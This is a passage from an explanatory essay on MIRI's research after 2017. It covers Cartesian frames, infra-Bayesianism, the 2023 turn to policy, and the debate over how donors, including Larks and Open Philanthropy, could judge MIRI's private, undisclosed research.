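One can picture it as a table. For example, the rows could be the agent's choices, "take the umbrella" and "leave it", and the columns could be the weather, "rain" and "sun". Each cell then describes how the day turns out. The agent can ensure an outcome if that outcome holds in every cell of some row, so it can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella. The same set of worlds allows many such tables, depending on which part of the situation one treats as the agent. Garrabrant used this to define what it means for one agent to be part of another.

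Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian spreads probability over complete descriptions of the world, and has few guarantees if the true one is not among them. Any reasoner smaller than its world is likely to be in this position. In a simplified version of Kosoy and Appel's approach, a hypothesis H is a whole set of probability distributions μ, which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then picks the policy π with the best worst case, where U is the value it places on an outcome:

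choose π to maximise min over μ in H of E[U | μ, π]

MIRI valued the theory because it seemed to apply to many of its problems, including decision theory and agents that are part of their environment. Neither framework shows how the private projects went. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, and most of its other research in 2020 was private too.

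### After 2020

MIRI (2024) reported that it had spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, talking with other researchers and writing up its general views on AI risk. It continued to support both Agent Foundations and the 2017 research on a smaller scale. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. The search did not produce a new technical programme to replace the old one. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

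In 2023 MIRI began to prioritise policy and public communication over research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they had anticipated. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

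One reader of the 2024 post questioned its pessimism about research. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and argued that because many of them shared the same background assumptions, their failure was little evidence of whether the problem could be solved. The reader compared them with the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, also disagreed. She argued in a footnote to the post that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should do more empirical work to support safety standards and regulation.

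## How donors could judge research they could not see

Donors to the 2018 fundraiser had little besides MIRI's word to judge the new research by. In its November 2018 update, MIRI explained at length why it was keeping most of its results private. Soares said he only wanted to convey his own thinking, not to make an argument that should persuade any rational person to adopt the same policy.

### MIRI's case for nondisclosure

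MIRI worried most that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. It contrasted two pieces of mathematics to show why it is hard to predict whether an insight will do so.

One was interval arithmetic, a method of controlling rounding errors. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. A program using interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and every operation returns bounds that are certain to contain the true answer:

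[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

√[a, b] = [√a, √b]

The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. Working this out took careful thought, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If alignment research led to insights like this, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible.

The other was probability theory. Nobody can sort cat pictures with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Yet it was central to how people discovered machine learning. A common way to train a classifier, for instance, is to minimise

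−log p(correct label | picture)

averaged over the training pictures, which is the statistician's method of maximum likelihood under another name. The mathematicians who founded probability theory could hardly have foreseen this use. MIRI thought a successful theory of alignable optimization might have similar consequences, so it favoured caution and possibly very long delays before publishing.

This worry matters less if deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, because MIRI's ideas would then have had little time to influence capabilities. Many at MIRI considered short timelines at least plausible, but Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

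MIRI also believed that its researchers thought better in private. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a lengthy process. The policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release. The evidence that privacy helped was their own impressions, but the effect is plausible. In a comment on the post that Bensinger shared on LessWrong, David Manheim described a similar cost in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public in case they give attackers ideas.

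MIRI's remaining argument was that its early ideas were of little use to anyone else. Soares compared them with the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electromagnetism but could convey it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce these to a few equations. Writing up half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares had found that people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work.

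The same research can be both too dangerous to publish and too obscure to be useful, because an idea that helps nobody today could lead to something powerful in ten years. This makes it difficult to say when MIRI should publish, since there is little point in sharing an idea while it is obscure, and once it is clear enough to be useful it may also be dangerous. MIRI responded by releasing results mainly when it expected a specific benefit to safety.

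### The costs MIRI accepted

MIRI conceded that the policy would make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, reduce the feedback it got from outside, and limit how much other researchers benefited from its insights. Secrecy would also bring social drawbacks and more administrative work. MIRI expected to find it harder to raise money, because prospective donors would struggle to tell whether the work was worth supporting.

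MIRI planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about failing to speed up other people's research. It thought it would probably suffer the other drawbacks "in full", including the harm to fundraising. MIRI said these drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less of a constraint, so MIRI could better afford to lose some donors.

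MIRI's policy of keeping research private could harm some outsiders more than its own account suggests. One commenter on Bensinger's post was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI agent does to its surroundings, and feared spending it on rediscovering something MIRI already knew. Another, Donald Hobson, pointed out that future recruits learn the field by reading MIRI's work, and suggested that MIRI publish even rough notes online once it was confident they were safe. Ben Pace thought the policy sensible for an organisation concerned only with research progress, but very bad for building the field.

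### Larks's objection

Larks, a writer with a background in institutional investment, had reviewed AI safety charities for donors every December since 2016. The 2018 review stated the problem most clearly. Larks accepted that secrecy might be necessary and was to be expected from an organisation in MIRI's position. But an organisation may also publish nothing because it has nothing to publish, because its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because it is doing something wrong. Donors who fund secret work on trust may end up paying charlatans. If they refuse, they give honest researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas to raise money.

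Bayes' rule shows how little a donor can learn from silence under such a policy. Let G mean that the research is going well, B that it is going badly, and S that the organisation publishes almost nothing that year. Then

P(G | S) / P(B | S) = P(G) / P(B) × P(S | G) / P(S | B)

Suppose an ordinary research group has a 10% chance of publishing nothing in a year when its work is going well and a 60% chance when it is going badly. A year without publications then cuts the odds that the work is going well to a sixth of what they were. If the group keeps nearly everything private, both chances are close to 100%, so a year without publications barely changes the donor's opinion.

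A donor who began with a high opinion of MIRI could therefore reasonably have kept giving. Larks had been a MIRI summer fellow, had friends there, and had donated for many years because its work seemed groundbreaking and hard to replace. But Larks stopped giving in 2018. Larks put this decision in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that readers of the review could form their own view first. Larks wrote that the lack of disclosure made it impossible to donate "in good faith", and that MIRI already had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation in the review, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Larks decided to give some money instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose work Larks found impressive in both quality and volume.

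Larks argued that a charity with large reserves is freer to go astray because it has less need to convince donors of its value. This is a bigger concern when donors cannot inspect the work, since the need to raise money may be one of the few remaining checks on the charity.

Larks reached the same decision in 2019, in almost the same words. Larks conceded that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent and so probably believed their work was important, but noted that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless projects. As an example of the harm isolation can do, Larks cited criticism by two academic philosophers of functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how an agent should choose. Larks thought the philosophers had mostly missed the point of the theory, but had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood the academic work they were arguing against.

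In the 2020 review, Larks was more positive about MIRI's staff, its track record and the little it had released, but still would not support a large organisation that had gone many years without tangible evidence. MIRI announced that the 2017 research had largely failed only after this review came out, so Larks did not rely on that news. The failure shows that the private work could be going badly while a sympathetic and careful outsider saw no sign of it. It does not prove that Larks was right, since well-chosen research often fails too.

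MIRI gave one hint in December 2019, when it admitted that progress was slower than it had expected. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that differences between charities' reports mostly reflect how inclined each one is to promote itself. That is a good reason not to compare MIRI's report with another charity's, but a weaker reason to ignore a change in MIRI's own tone, because a habit of optimism should affect each year's report about equally. Donors who compared MIRI's reports from year to year would have had a little warning.

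### Asking insiders to vouch for the work

Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks had not heard of any such arrangement at MIRI in 2018.

As MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate to judge the research, but it had found MIRI hard to judge even when more of the work was public. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, it explained that it gave only $500,000 in 2016 because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had trouble evaluating the technical quality of the work. It renewed its support in 2017 with $3.75 million over three years.

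After MIRI adopted nondisclosure, Open Philanthropy increased its funding. In 2019 it recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). In 2020 it recommended $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and calculated that this grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

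Neither grant page includes a new assessment of the research. On both, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the process. Staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations reviewed materials the organisations had submitted, and met to discuss them. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals.

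Open Philanthropy did not say whether MIRI's materials included any private research. Members may have seen some or learned about it informally, but donors had no grounds to assume that they had.

Averaging also means that a large grant need not reflect a consensus that the research is good. Suppose three members of a committee of five would give a charity nothing and each of the other two would give it $5 million. The charity gets $2 million, although most of the committee would have turned it down. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgment, and it suits a funder that is willing to back long shots.

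Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was not providing the oversight and vetting it ideally would, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. The grants showed that some well-informed people thought MIRI worth funding, but the grants could not substitute for an inspection of MIRI's private work.

The 2020 grant also appeared for a time to have another donor's backing. MIRI reported that about $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and that a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, had made the other $1.46 million possible. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists the grant as $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than the full amount.

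Karnofsky (2019) explained in an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Open Philanthropy dropped the planned partnership after Delo faced legal charges. Open Philanthropy never received any money from Delo, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid for the affected grants in full. The lower figure is probably the original split, which nobody corrected. Delo's money would have added little reassurance anyway, because he had planned to let Open Philanthropy decide where it went.

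### Judging by past results and public work

A donor without access to the private work could rely on MIRI's record. Soares appealed to that record in the 2018 update, listing logical induction, several decision theories and early statements of important alignment problems among MIRI's contributions. MIRI also suggested that people who were not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory would probably not be excited by the new work either.

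The test is useful for donors who already disliked MIRI's approach, since it implies they should not give. It is less useful for those who liked the old research, because success at mathematics is some evidence of good judgment about a software project but hardly enough to show that the project is working. That evidence also ages, and by December 2020 the results MIRI had achieved before the policy were at least two years old.

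Donors could not safely treat MIRI's newer public work as a sample of everything it was doing. Pollsters can learn about a whole country from a thousand people because they try to choose them without regard to their answers. MIRI chose which results to release by their expected effect on safety, and most of its public papers came from other lines of research. Donors could not tell from the public work whether MIRI was holding back its best private results as dangerous or had no good ones. MIRI itself said in 2020 that its public work was not representative.

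That year shows how misleading the sample could be. Larks praised Garrabrant's posts on Cartesian frames, along with other public writing by MIRI staff. In the same month, MIRI's leaders reported that their main private project had largely failed. Both judgments could be right, because they were about different research.

Larks considered two other safeguards. Donors could fund secret work only by people whose moral code they understood and trusted, but Larks did not think MIRI met that standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Donors could also hope that employees would expose any wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Neither safeguard would help much with the likelier problem of honest people working hard on something that fails.

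Paying for results afterwards would deal with that problem more directly. Larks planned in 2018 to start rewarding individual researchers for useful work they had already done, because the usual system pays in advance for uncertain output. But MIRI needed to pay salaries before it had results, and donors could reward only the work it eventually disclosed. Larks was aware of at least one piece of work that MIRI had withheld in 2010 and, as far as Larks knew, had never released.

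### The 2025 exchange

The question came up again in December 2025, when a reader of MIRI's new fundraiser post asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over the previous several years. The reader thought that withholding research might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but that it was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public. The reader suggested that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could say roughly what kind of work they involved, how many hours they had taken and whether they were still going.

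This is a modest request, and MIRI could probably have met much of it without revealing any ideas. A list of hours and costs would show how much MIRI was committing to each project and when it gave up on one, though not whether the research was good.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote the reply, which Sabien later identified as "my response" when reposting the question. Sabien said MIRI published no exhaustive lists because it wanted to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in detail. Secrecy, Sabien said, was not the reason. MIRI was therefore seeking donors who accepted that most attempts would fail and a few might succeed spectacularly. Donors who wanted a specific, known product "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI".

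That is an honest description of the bargain, but a donor who accepts high variance still needs a way to tell good bets from bad ones. In a follow-up, the reader asked which past projects had been great successes, which failures had been justified, and what either implied about the team's ability to carry out new projects. The reader added that other charities with equally varied projects had to answer such questions for their funders.

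A MIRI employee, probably Sabien again, replied with a personal opinion, rating the Agent Foundations work and MIRI's 2025 book on superintelligence as clear successes. In the same comment, the employee defended a research push from "2020/2021" as the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing, and called it an ambitious project involving many people and a speculative idea.

This comment may refer to the research that began in 2017, which some staff were still trying to rescue after December 2020. The description matches that research, but the dates match only loosely, and MIRI was also looking for other plans in 2021. The comment is therefore uncertain evidence about the work that donors helped to fund in 2018.

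The employee also believed that MIRI's internal estimates of its chances of success were fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the projects it gave a 20% chance succeed. Donors could check this without seeing any research if MIRI recorded each estimate in advance and later published it with the outcome. The employee cited no such record, and said that past projects had no real analogies to future ones because MIRI intended to try things it had never done.

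MIRI called its 2025 appeal the strongest in its history, although it fell well short of the target. Evidently many donors did not need the list the reader had asked for. But most of the money was for communication and policy work, and anyone can read a book or a draft treaty, so the result is weak evidence of how willing donors would be to fund secret research again.
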